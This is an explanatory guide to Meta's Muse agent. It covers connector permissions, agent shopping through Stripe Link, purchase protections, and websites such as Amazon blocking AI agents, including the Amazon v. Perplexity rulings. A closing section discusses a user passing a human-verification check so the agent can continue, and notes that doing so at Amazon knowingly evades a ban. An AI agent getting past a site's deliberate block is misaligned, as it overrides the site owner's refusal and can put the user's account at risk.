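Services like these normally use a standard called OAuth to give one program access to another. When the freelance designer from the earlier examples connects Canva, she signs in on Canva's own page, which shows her what access Muse is requesting. If she agrees, Canva gives Muse a token, a long string of characters that lets it use certain parts of her account without her password.

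She can narrow the connection in Muse's settings, and some services let her limit access more precisely. GitHub, for instance, lets people pick which code projects an app may open. She can also connect an account that has few permissions. If an assistant's login to the shop allows viewing orders but not changing prices, a connection made with that login should have the same limits.

In *How to restrict Claude's data access when using the Klaviyo MCP connector*, a thread on Klaviyo's customer forum, a user wanted to give Anthropic's assistant less than the full access it requested. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The person who replied acknowledged that a straightforward answer about permissions was hard to find, and suggested setting up a custom connector. Adding a short instruction to the connector's address turns off every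 tool that can change the account, and another instruction restricts what the assistant can read. It is unclear whether Muse's custom connectors accept the same instructions, but a business with a large customer list has good reason to ask Klaviyo before connecting Muse.

Anyone who disconnects a service in Muse should also remove Muse from the list of connected apps in that service's own settings, because this cancels the token with the service that issued it. Changing the password may not be enough, since an app with a valid token can often connect without the password.

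Disconnecting also does not delete what Muse has already collected, such as a spreadsheet of customers saved on its virtual computer. The user should delete such files and tell Muse to forget anything it has learned from them.

### How connectors compare with the browser

A small business will probably need both connectors and Muse's browser, because a local wholesaler or a town council is unlikely to offer a connector.

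Connectors are usually more reliable than the browser. If the designer asks for last month's sales, QuickBooks can send Muse a list in which every amount, date and customer is labeled. In the browser, Muse has to find the right menu, choose the dates, wait for the report and read the figures from the page. It could miss the second page of results or get stuck when the site requires a code from her phone. A site redesign can also break a routine that worked the week before. But a connector only offers the functions its developers included, so Muse may still need the browser for an unusual report.

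The two methods also give the service different information. A request through a connector identifies the app and the customer who authorised it, so QuickBooks can record what the app does, limit how many requests it makes or cut it off. With the browser, QuickBooks receives a visit from a data-centre computer signed in as the designer. It may treat the visit as hers, or it may block it as a possible break-in.

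This difference also affects permissions. A website generally lets a signed-in visitor do everything the account allows, so a browser session can't be limited to reading. The designer might restrict the QuickBooks connector to reading, then later sign in to QuickBooks in Muse's browser to download a form. While that session lasts, Muse can edit her accounts, subject only to Sentinel's checks and her approval. Signing out ends that access.

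Some business software, such as an office file server, runs on a private network. Tailscale, which sells software that links computers into such networks, says Muse comes with its product built in. The integration lets the network's owner control what Muse can reach. For example, a firm could give it access to the file server but not the security cameras.

### An example: from sales figures to a campaign

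Suppose the designer also sells prints and postcards of her illustrations through a Shopify shop. She asks Muse to plan a spring campaign for her most profitable product and to spend no more than €200 on advertising. This table lists the minimum permissions each step would need.

| Step | Connector | Permission | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most profitable product | Shopify and QuickBooks | Read | None for each search |
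| Choose the customers to email | Klaviyo | Read | None for each search |
| Make a picture for the email and the ad | Canva | Create designs | Possibly, if the request draws on private data |
| Write the email | Klaviyo | Create drafts | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Send the email | Klaviyo | Send | Text, recipients and time |
| Set up the ad | Meta ad account | Create campaigns | Ad, audience and budget |
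| Start the ad | None | None | She turns it on herself in Ads Manager |

Muse first has to combine the sales recorded in Shopify with the costs recorded in QuickBooks. She sold 120 prints and 300 postcards last spring. After costs, each print earned €15 and each postcard €1, for totals of €1,800 and €300, so Muse recommends the prints. Connecting several services is most useful for questions like this, because neither Shopify's order list nor the accounts alone would have given the answer so easily.

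Next, Muse finds 400 people in Klaviyo who have bought from her before and designs a picture in Canva. Pogorelec quotes Cameron Adams, Canva's chief product officer, as saying that Muse can help turn an early idea into something "on-brand, editable and ready to share". Because the design is editable, the designer can open it in Canva and move a badly placed line of text without asking Muse to start again.

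Muse should request approval before sending the email. The designer cannot check 400 addresses one by one, but she can check how many there are and how Muse chose them. If the request shows 2,500 recipients, Muse has probably selected her whole mailing list instead of only earlier buyers.

She should also check the offer. Suppose the prints cost €30 and Muse has added a 20 per cent discount to make the email more attractive. The €6 discount cuts her profit on each print from €15 to €9, so she needs to sell 23 extra prints instead of 14 to cover the €200 ad. The discount may still be a good idea if it brings in many more buyers, but that is a business decision she could easily miss if she reads the email only for spelling mistakes.

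The ad has an additional safeguard. Cross reports that new campaigns created through Muse arrive paused in Ads Manager, the website where businesses control their advertising on Meta's apps, and the owner has to activate them there. She can therefore review the ad a second time, including its daily budget and end date, before it costs her anything. The same applies to campaigns made with the 29 advertising tools that Meta opened to AI assistants in April 2026.

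After a week she can ask Muse how the campaign did. If the ad sold only ten prints at the discounted price, it brought in €90 but cost €200. She should have Muse compare the ad report with the orders in Shopify, because some people who saw the ad will also have got the email and might have bought a print without the ad.

### Why Meta is courting small businesses

Small firms buy a lot of advertising on Meta's apps. Before Muse, the company had already built similar help into its older assistant. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* describes an app that tells businesses which of their posts and ads are working, and notes that this applies Meta's AI to the part of the company that makes the money. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) presents the small-business tools as a way to find new revenue to fund Meta's pursuit of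 superintelligence. Subscriptions could provide some of that revenue, and owners may also buy more ads if advertising becomes easier.

A personal agent is also relatively easy for small firms to adopt, because the owner often handles the marketing, accounts and customer emails alone and can connect all three without asking an IT department. But many owners won't know what to ask for. In an interview reported by Social Media Today, Zuckerberg said that a big problem with AI is that "a lot of people don't know what to do with it", and that an agent can help by suggesting tasks. He also said that people could connect Muse to their Meta ad accounts for marketing guidance.

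Meta makes broad promises to business owners. In the October release notes, it invites them to "find new customers" by giving Muse a business goal, and says that "it gets it done", with the owner's approval. It then lists more modest tasks, such as client pitches and product pages, which can help a business find customers but don't guarantee any. Foroudian mentions an even broader goal, "run my business", for which Muse would work through multi-step tasks, suggest ideas and point out anomalies in the finances. Revell (2026), in *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*, mentions narrower jobs, such as drafting ad campaigns and analysing social media figures.

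At the launch, Alexandr Wang said that plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers were already using Muse to make their businesses more efficient (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs*). Three weeks later, Meta said in a press release that owners' most common request was to find out what was and wasn't working in their ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse AI use cases for businesses*). Many owners also worked out the structure of a new campaign in conversation with Muse.

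These accounts describe how Meta says people use the agent, but they include no measured results, such as hours saved or changes in sales. Pogorelec, Hutchinson and Foroudian report Meta's examples without testing them, so their articles can't show how well Muse does these jobs. An owner can test Muse by asking about a month they already understand. If it finds the late invoice and the failed promotion that the owner remembers, its analysis of the current month deserves more trust.

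Owners should be more cautious about advice on advertising, because Meta profits when they buy more ads. There is no evidence that Muse recommends Meta's ads unfairly. However, Meta suggests asking Muse how to improve the performance of Meta ads, which assumes that the owner should keep buying them. The designer could instead ask how best to spend €200, with a stall at a local market or a better photograph of the prints as options. Meta promises not to share people's Muse conversations or the data on their virtual computers with its ad systems.

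### Connecting an employer's account

A business owner can decide alone whether Muse may read the company's books, but an employee usually can't, even if the software lets them make the connection. The files in a work Dropbox account belong to the employer, and some may be subject to a contract or a privacy law. Connecting the account lets Muse copy those files to a virtual computer that Meta runs and the employee controls. Freelancers can have the same problem. A designer who has been invited into a client's Asana workspace should ask the client before connecting it to Muse.

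AI products for workplaces give the employer more control. In the business version of Claude, an organisation's owner decides which connectors are available and which groups of staff can use each one. For connectors that offer the choice, the owner can allow only reading, or decide whether tools that make changes run freely, need approval first or are blocked. Each employee then connects their own account, and Claude gets no more access than that person already has. In Notion, only the workspace owner can set up the Asana connector, and they must also be an Asana administrator if the company has Asana's Enterprise plan.

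Muse started as a consumer product, and companies had little control over it. Two weeks after the launch, Columbus (2026) found in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that corporate security teams had no central view of what the agent could access. A week later, Meta released the connectors for small businesses, which let employees connect more company accounts.

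A company's administrators can still require approval in Slack, GitHub and Google's office software before anyone connects an outside app, and can usually list the apps that staff have already connected. If they block Muse in one of these services, the connector for that service will not work. Removing the Muse app from work laptops is much less effective, because an employee can connect the same work account from a personal phone.

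The browser is harder to supervise because an employee who signs in to a work website through Muse does not add an app to the administrator's list. The company might notice a login from an unfamiliar data centre, or it could block Muse's virtual computer by accepting logins only from computers it manages. A small firm without such systems has to rely on staff to follow a clear rule.

Permissions that are too wide can cause trouble without any attack. ad-cloud-sec's *Securing the Claude Enterprise M365 Connector* examines a read-only connector that can reach only what the signed-in user could already open. The blog calls that description "accurate and insufficient". Its concerns include the connector's ability to search the whole organisation's files and to combine what it finds. Colleagues share folders too widely and forget about them, so most employees can open many more documents than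 they ever look at, and an assistant can search all of those documents in seconds.

The same could happen with Muse. Suppose a colleague accidentally shared a payroll folder with the entire company and nobody noticed. A salesperson who has connected Muse to the company's Dropbox asks it to estimate a project's cost for a client pitch. Muse finds the salaries, uses them in its calculation and includes a table of them in the draft. The salesperson might check only the total before approving the pitch.

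Connecting an administrator's account makes such mistakes more likely. Notion lets large companies connect Asana through a service account, which belongs to the organisation instead of a person. This connection can include private tasks that are not part of any project. That may suit a company-wide search tool that administrators supervise. For a personal agent, it is safer to connect an ordinary account, share only the folders the work requires and disconnect the account when the project ends. An employee who leaves should delete the company's files from Muse's virtual computer, because the employer can close the work account but cannot reach the copies.

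## Letting Muse shop and pay

Suppose a teacher in Ohio asks Muse to buy a white desk lamp with a dimmer for no more than $80, including tax and delivery. Muse can search for and compare lamps by itself, but to buy one it needs a shop that will accept the order and a way to pay. At launch, payments went through Link, a service owned by the payments company Stripe. If the wrong lamp arrives, the teacher may have to deal with Meta, Stripe and the shop.

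### From the request to the delivery

Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on launch day, found that it can look for products by browsing shops' websites or by searching Shopify Catalog, a database of exact product data from shops that use Shopify's software. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported his findings.

Muse might find three lamps. The first costs $52 but has no dimmer, the second costs $64 plus $6 for delivery, and the third costs $79 before tax, and the tax would take it over the limit. The teacher chooses the second. Before ordering, she should ask Muse whether the shop accepts returns and how much they cost.

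Muse then puts the lamp in the shop's basket, goes to the checkout and asks her to approve the total of $75 with tax. Link calls this a spend request. Its general rules for agents require a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a login stored on the user's device), so she may also have to confirm with one of these. Link's help page gives two different deadlines for answering, 10 minutes and 30 minutes. If she misses the deadline, she isn't charged and Muse can ask again, but a purchase that Muse prepares overnight will probably lapse.

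Once she approves, Link reserves the money and Muse places the order. The charge can stay pending for up to seven days while the shop confirms it. The shop sends the receipt and delivers the lamp. If no receipt arrives, she can check Muse's audit trail, because Muse may have given the shop a different email address from the one saved in Link. The shop also handles returns, under its own deadlines and fees.

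### How Link hides the real card

More than a million businesses accept Link, and Muse can pay them with any method the user has saved in Link. For other shops, Stripe creates a virtual card that works for a single purchase, and Muse enters its number in the shop's payment form. Neither Muse nor the shop receives the user's real card number, and the virtual number would be useless to anyone who later stole it from the shop's records.

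Muse receives some payment information. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), users who connect an agent to Link agree to share details such as their name, phone number, delivery address and the last four digits of their cards.

The one-time card limits how much Muse can spend, but it doesn't guarantee that Muse buys the right product. In Link, the user's approval covers only the amount. If Muse puts a black lamp in the basket instead of the white one, and it also costs $75, the payment will go through. The teacher should look at the basket before she approves. According to Kaziukėnas, she can also decline Muse's checkout and finish the order on the shop's website herself.

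Paying this way has some other drawbacks:

- Link sometimes charges the user through a separate payment method, in which case they lose the rewards and benefits of their own card.
- Link sets a daily spending limit, which users cannot raise.
- Users may connect an agent only for personal purchases unless Stripe agrees otherwise. Meta markets Muse to small businesses, so an owner who wants it to order office supplies should check this first.
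- Link offers its agent wallet to people who created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. The list does not include the United Kingdom or any EU country, so Muse's users there may have to pay the shop themselves.

### What the purchase protections cover

Meta announced that Muse was the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which are free to the user. Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists four. The first three can apply to any purchase made with Link, but the fourth, a refund guarantee, applies only to purchases made through Muse.

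| Protection | Maximum per claim | How it might help the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | Someone steals the lamp from her doorstep |
| No-fee returns | $250 | The shop charges her $9 to send it back |
| Price protection | $500 | The shop cuts the price by $10 soon afterwards |
| Refund guarantee | $1,000 | The shop refuses to take back an undamaged lamp |

The last example is an inference from Meta's name for this protection, "return guarantee", which suggests that it covers returns the shop won't accept.

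Paying with Link does not guarantee this cover. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) lists the shop and the product among the factors that determine eligibility. Link sends a confirmation email when a purchase qualifies. The insurance agency Cover Genius handles claims, and Stripe accepts no obligation to pay if the insurer refuses.

Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes damaged goods (which may instead qualify under the first protection), used, personalised and perishable goods, jewellery, art, software, tickets, delivery charges, taxes and anything for professional use. Link's *What’s not covered for return fee protection?* has many of the same exclusions. Several purchases Meta suggests for Muse, including ingredients for a meal and airline tickets, are on these lists.

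Link promises the protections "wherever Muse is available" on its coverage page, but its *What are purchase protections?* limits them to the United States. Stripe's terms, which are the actual agreement with the user, also restrict them to US residents. A Canadian should not count on the protections without a confirmation email.

### Whether Shop Pay and 1Password have arrived

In its September announcement, Meta described support for Shop Pay and 1Password as "coming soon". Shop Pay is Shopify's checkout service, which stores a shopper's card and address for use at any shop that offers it.

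Shopify described Shop Pay as already available in Muse, according to RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*, but Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* noted that this conflicted with Meta's account. Two weeks after the launch, Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, reported an agreement between the companies but gave no date by which all users would have the checkout. On 1 October, Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, still described purchases at Shopify stores as a future feature.

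It is unclear whether Shop Pay has since reached everyone. A user can check by asking Muse to buy something from a Shopify store and looking at the payment options before approving the purchase. It is also unclear whether Meta has added 1Password. Without it, people can still type a shop's password into Muse's browser.

### Shops that have agreed to deal with Muse

Shopify has opened the largest group of shops to Muse. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* that the agent would be able to buy from every Shopify store. Many owners did not make this choice individually, because a default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day, as Manic (2026) explained in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*. Vaizle reports that owners can turn this setting off and then manage each channel themselves,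 choosing separately whether to list products and whether to allow direct checkout. The designer who sells prints through Shopify might therefore find that Muse is already offering them to shoppers.

On 21 October, Walmart announced its plans for shopping agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The Walmart Agent Gateway gives agents their own route into the shop, because Walmart considers its public website slow and error-prone for them, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The gateway started as a test version for companies and developers.

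Walmart also announced Agent Profiles, which let customers control what an agent may buy. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card (eNCA, *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own*, 2026). Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, and Walmart keeps the agent's orders separate from their own (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives $50 and $100 as examples of limits. Meta promises that Muse will check with users before each purchase, so Muse users may still have to approve purchases within a Walmart limit. Stripe also plans to add spending limits to Link (Stripe, *Giving agents the ability to pay*).

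By late November, shoppers could use Muse to search Walmart's Black Friday deals and compare products. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) adds that Muse cannot see a customer's Walmart shopping history.

Meta launched Muse in the United Kingdom with eight retail partners. AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026) names ASOS, Marks and Spencer, JD Sports, the Debenhams Group, LookFantastic and Sainsbury's among them. It is unclear whether Muse can complete orders with all eight partners or can only help people find products at some of them.

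The million businesses that accept Link have agreed to a way of paying, but they don't necessarily welcome an AI agent as the customer.

### How an agreed checkout differs from a public website

Like a connector, an agreed checkout lets Muse and the shop exchange labelled data and lets the shop know that it is dealing with an agent. When using a public website in the browser, Muse could choose the wrong colour from a menu or miss a box that adds a $12 warranty.

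The shop may also mistake Muse for an attacker. Brent W. Peterson, who writes about shopping by AI agents, told Kaziukėnas that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots" that shops have fought for years. Some shops object to agents on principle, and Amazon refuses Muse altogether.

An agreed checkout is more dependable, but it can give the shop more influence over what the user sees. In *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Manic (2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. If the teacher asks for the cheapest suitable lamp at Walmart, Muse can only find the cheapest one on the list Walmart gives it. She could also ask it to check two other shops.

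### Who pays when Muse buys the wrong thing

The user usually bears the loss, unless the shop accepts a return or one of the protections applies. Stripe's terms make users responsible for an agent's purchases "as if you had taken the action yourself", including those caused by software bugs, misread instructions or hallucinations (false information that an AI model produces). Stripe makes an exception for its own technical failures.

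Stripe protects US consumers against unauthorised transactions, but it does not treat such purchases as unauthorised. If Muse picks the wrong product, Link will not review a refund request and tells the user to contact the company that runs the agent, which is Meta. Meta's launch announcement mentions Link's protections but does not promise that Meta itself will pay for Muse's mistakes.

Link may help with payment errors, such as a double charge, a charge the user never approved or one made after they disconnected the agent. Users have to ask within 120 days, and Link refunds no more than $500 per transaction.

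The shop is still the seller, so it is responsible for faulty goods and for sending something other than what Muse ordered. But if Muse ordered a black lamp and a black lamp arrived, the shop has made no mistake.

| What went wrong | Whom to contact first | What the user could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Muse ordered the wrong lamp | The shop, to arrange a return | Return costs, or the full price if the shop refuses |
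| The shop sent the wrong lamp | The shop | Probably nothing if the shop corrects it |
| Link charged for the lamp twice | The shop, then Link | Nothing if either refunds the extra charge |
| Someone stole the lamp after delivery | Cover Genius | The full price if the purchase was not eligible |

If the shop takes back the black lamp but keeps the $6 delivery charge and charges $9 for return postage, Muse's mistake costs the teacher $15. No-fee returns might cover the $9. If the shop sold the lamp as non-returnable, she could lose the full $75 unless the refund guarantee applies.

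She can also dispute the charge under her bank or card company's rules. Because she approved the payment, she would have a better case if the shop had described the lamp wrongly than if Muse had chosen badly. Before contacting anyone, she should save her original request, the approval request and the shop's product page, which together can show whether Muse or the shop made the mistake.

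## When a website blocks Muse

The teacher in Ohio may never reach the payment step, because the shop's website may block Muse. Some companies deliberately exclude AI agents. Others allow agents, or have no policy on them, but use security software that misidentifies Muse as a malicious program. Parvez (2026) mentions both causes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The teacher can sometimes get past a mistaken block, but if the ban is deliberate, she will have to choose another shop or place the order herself.

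### How bot detection mistakes an agent for an attacker

Websites use bot detection because automated visitors can do a lot of harm. Scrapers copy a shop's prices and descriptions in bulk, and fraudsters use programs to test stolen passwords and card numbers. A website usually has to judge visitors by technical signs, such as their network address, browser and speed.

Some refusal notices mention these signs. HUMAN Security's *Why was I blocked?* lists browsers that have turned off JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. In *Firefox is being blocked by some websites*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum, a user copied a notice suggesting that they might be clicking much faster than a human would. That user was a person with an ordinary browser, so the software can also mistake people for bots.

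Muse shows several of the same signs. Software operates its browser, Muse can go through pages quickly, and its requests come from a data centre, while most shoppers connect from home or through a phone network. A program that tests stolen cards may look much the same. Muse has a customer's permission, but an ordinary page request doesn't prove that.

If the software can't determine whether a visitor is human, the website may show a verification prompt, often called a CAPTCHA. The visitor might have to type distorted letters, pick out photos of buses or hold down a button. Walmart's version reads "Activate and hold the button to confirm that you're human", according to *Walmart blocked by "Robot or Human?" check*, a thread on the forum of Distill, a tool that monitors web pages for changes. The user who started the thread saw the prompt every time they tested an alert.

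These prompts check whether a person is operating the browser. The teacher may be in a classroom while Muse shops, so Muse can fail the check even though a real customer wants the lamp.

### What the user sees

A deliberate ban is easiest to recognise when the company announces it, as Amazon does with a notice about unauthorised AI agents. An automatic refusal tends to be vaguer. Muse might report that the site denied access, asked for proof that the visitor is human or never finished loading a page. The problem may also come and go, because the site's blocking software checks each visit separately.

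Companies can also enforce a ban without announcing it, using the same prompts that stop agents by accident. Users then can't easily tell a deliberate block from a security fault, as 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) points out. The company's terms of use may help, since some prohibit automated tools. If the company has announced a partnership with Meta, the block is more likely to be accidental.

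### Amazon's ban

Amazon was restricting AI companies' bots a year before Muse came out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon added six more to its robots.txt file in August 2025. A robots.txt file is a public list of the bots that a website's owner wants to keep away. It works only if the owner knows the bot's name and the bot's operator chooses to comply. According to Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), Amazon had no name to list for Muse, so it relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

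After Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, first reported the block that night.

People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a pop-up. In it, Amazon wrote that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use, which its customers had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, collects the charges that Amazon made to several news outlets over the following day:

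- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the shop.
- Muse does not identify itself while browsing.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts.

Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment. In its launch announcement, published twelve days before the block, Meta wrote that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

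TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes the two companies' accounts as partly contradictory, but they could both be true. The agent can't see the password, but Meta stores a working login to an Amazon account, and Amazon accuses Meta of storing the login as well as capturing it. The next section describes how outsiders can test the accusation about identity.

TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. By mid-October, users of Grok, ChatGPT Dots and Instinct, another personal agent, were reporting that their agents could not use Amazon either, according to a Verge article excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Some of those failures may have been accidental.

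### Refusals at other companies

By October, banks, airlines and many other businesses were blocking Muse and its competitors. The table combines companies' statements and users' complaints reported by 24matins and Slashdot. Not all of the complaints are about Muse.

| Company | What the company or its users report | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | The banks keep agents out of customers' accounts, citing security | Yes |
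| Delta | No outside agent may search for or book flights, though Delta is studying the technology | Yes |
| United | Its terms prohibit automated tools without written permission | Yes |
| Yelp | It admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme | Yes |
| eBay | It says it does not ban every shopping agent, but some users report suspended accounts | Unclear |
| Cars.com, Amtrak | Users say the sites used to work with their agents and no longer do | Unclear |
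| Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas | Users report blocks on social media | Unclear |
| Walmart | Its human-verification check stops agents | Probably not |

Walmart is the clearest case of a site blocking Muse by accident. It is one of Muse's retail partners, and Meta promoted the partnership at its Connect conference in September. Walmart told reporters that it wants to be wherever its customers are, including in AI agents, but users still reported being blocked. The likely cause is the button for confirming that a visitor is human. An agent has to stop working when the button appears, and the interruption can make the check fail, after which the site ejects the agent. Walmart's new gateway for agents should prevent this.

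A shop can also block Muse without having decided anything about agents. Many websites leave bot detection to Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between them and their visitors. Cloudflare changed its default settings for bots on 15 September, a week after Muse's launch. Some people suspect that this increased the blocking, but that is unproven, and Cloudflare told reporters it had no specific data to share.

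Yelp's policy will probably stop Muse from doing many small errands through the site, such as joining a restaurant's waiting list, booking a table or getting a quote from a plumber, unless Meta pays for a licence. Yelp controls the page, so it can block Muse even if the restaurant would be happy to take the booking.

### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

Security is the strongest reason to block an agent, especially for a bank. If software signs in to a customer's account from an unfamiliar computer, the bank has to work out whether the customer or a thief sent it. Even an agent sent by the customer could misread an instruction or follow a prompt injection, and money that has left an account can be hard to recover. A shop has less to lose, but its customers' accounts still contain addresses, saved cards and order histories.

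Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson also said, according to Constantin, that services like Muse should work openly and accept a business's decision on whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' tickets. The comparison has some merit because a shop has to deal with an agent's mistakes, such as handling the return when Muse orders the wrong lamp.

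Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, makes the broader point that a business that has spent twenty years getting to know its customers doesn't want an intermediary to keep the data and take a share of the profit. Agents could also reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, which TechSpot puts at $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its total revenue, because sponsored products have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item.

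One argument for admitting agents is that the customer chose the agent and has the right to use the account. The teacher could ask her husband to order the lamp, and few shops would object. Neely reports that Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Delegation may matter most to people who find websites hard to use, such as someone with poor eyesight who can describe a lamp more easily than find one on a crowded results page.

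Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a similar agent. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). It also compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages and complete forms, and that Perplexity had likened its own product to an efficient human shopper.

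Concerns about security and accountability more clearly justify setting conditions for agents than banning them all. A shop could require an agent to identify itself, limit what it may buy and ask the customer to confirm each order. Walmart is trying something close to this. A shop that would still refuse an agent that met all these conditions is mainly protecting its customer relationship and its advertising. That is an ordinary business interest, but it is a weaker reason than security or accountability to override a customer's wish to use an agent, particularly when the shop is as large as Amazon and some products are hard to find elsewhere.

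### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's docket page, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and that this broke federal and California laws against hacking.

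On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's systems. She found that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order during the appeal.

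On 4 August a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had shown large enough losses, but the judges concluded that it would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

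Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the judges' technical reasoning. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and the user as the one accessing Amazon. They said an earlier case, in which Facebook successfully sued Power Ventures, was different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

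MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also held that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and it found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

The judges kept the decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open contract claims and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They did not order Amazon to admit anyone's agent, so it may use technical means to keep Muse out, even if it can't get a court to treat a similar agent's maker as a hacker.

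Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse. On 21 September it also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, in which it relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court. Constantin writes that the accusation concerns a statement contradicted by evidence from servers. Amazon may therefore be disputing the technical account on which it lost.

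The August ruling protects Meta less clearly than it does Perplexity. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact the website directly. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents that don't go through the user's own computer carry more legal risk.

Meta could answer that each virtual computer serves one user and follows that user's instructions. In a comment at the end of McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a copyright case that might support this argument. Cablevision offered video recording as a service, and a court held that its customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But that case was not about hacking, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide how the hacking laws apply to an agent like Muse.

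If the law treats the user as the visitor to a shop, the user may also be the one who breaks the shop's rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against people who use agents. He sees a danger in letting websites create legal barriers through their terms, because people would have to check for permission before every visit. He also finds it hard to explain why the law should ignore a website owner's clear refusal. For now, a user is probably more likely to lose an account than be sued.

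### What to do when a task stalls

The teacher should first find out how far Muse got. If it stopped before asking her to approve the payment, it has not bought anything. If she had already approved it, she should check whether the order went through before trying again, because she could end up buying two lamps.

If the website requires proof that she is human, she can open Muse's browser and complete the check herself. This doesn't always work, because the website may also block the browser itself. The verification service trycap.dev blocks AI agent browsers and tells people to use a standard one, according to its help page. Passing the check in Safari on her iPad won't get Muse through either, since Muse's browser runs on a different computer.

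Taking over is reasonable at a shop like Walmart, which wants agents to bring it customers. At Amazon, she would be knowingly evading a ban and could put her account at risk. If she gave Muse her Amazon password, she should remove it, because Muse can no longer use it.

For tasks she repeats, a connector or an agreed checkout is better. She could ask Muse to look for the same lamp at one of its retail partners, which include Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, or at one of the many smaller shops that sell through Shopify. If Yelp stops Muse from booking a table, the restaurant may take bookings on its own website, and a paying user in the United States can have Muse phone instead.

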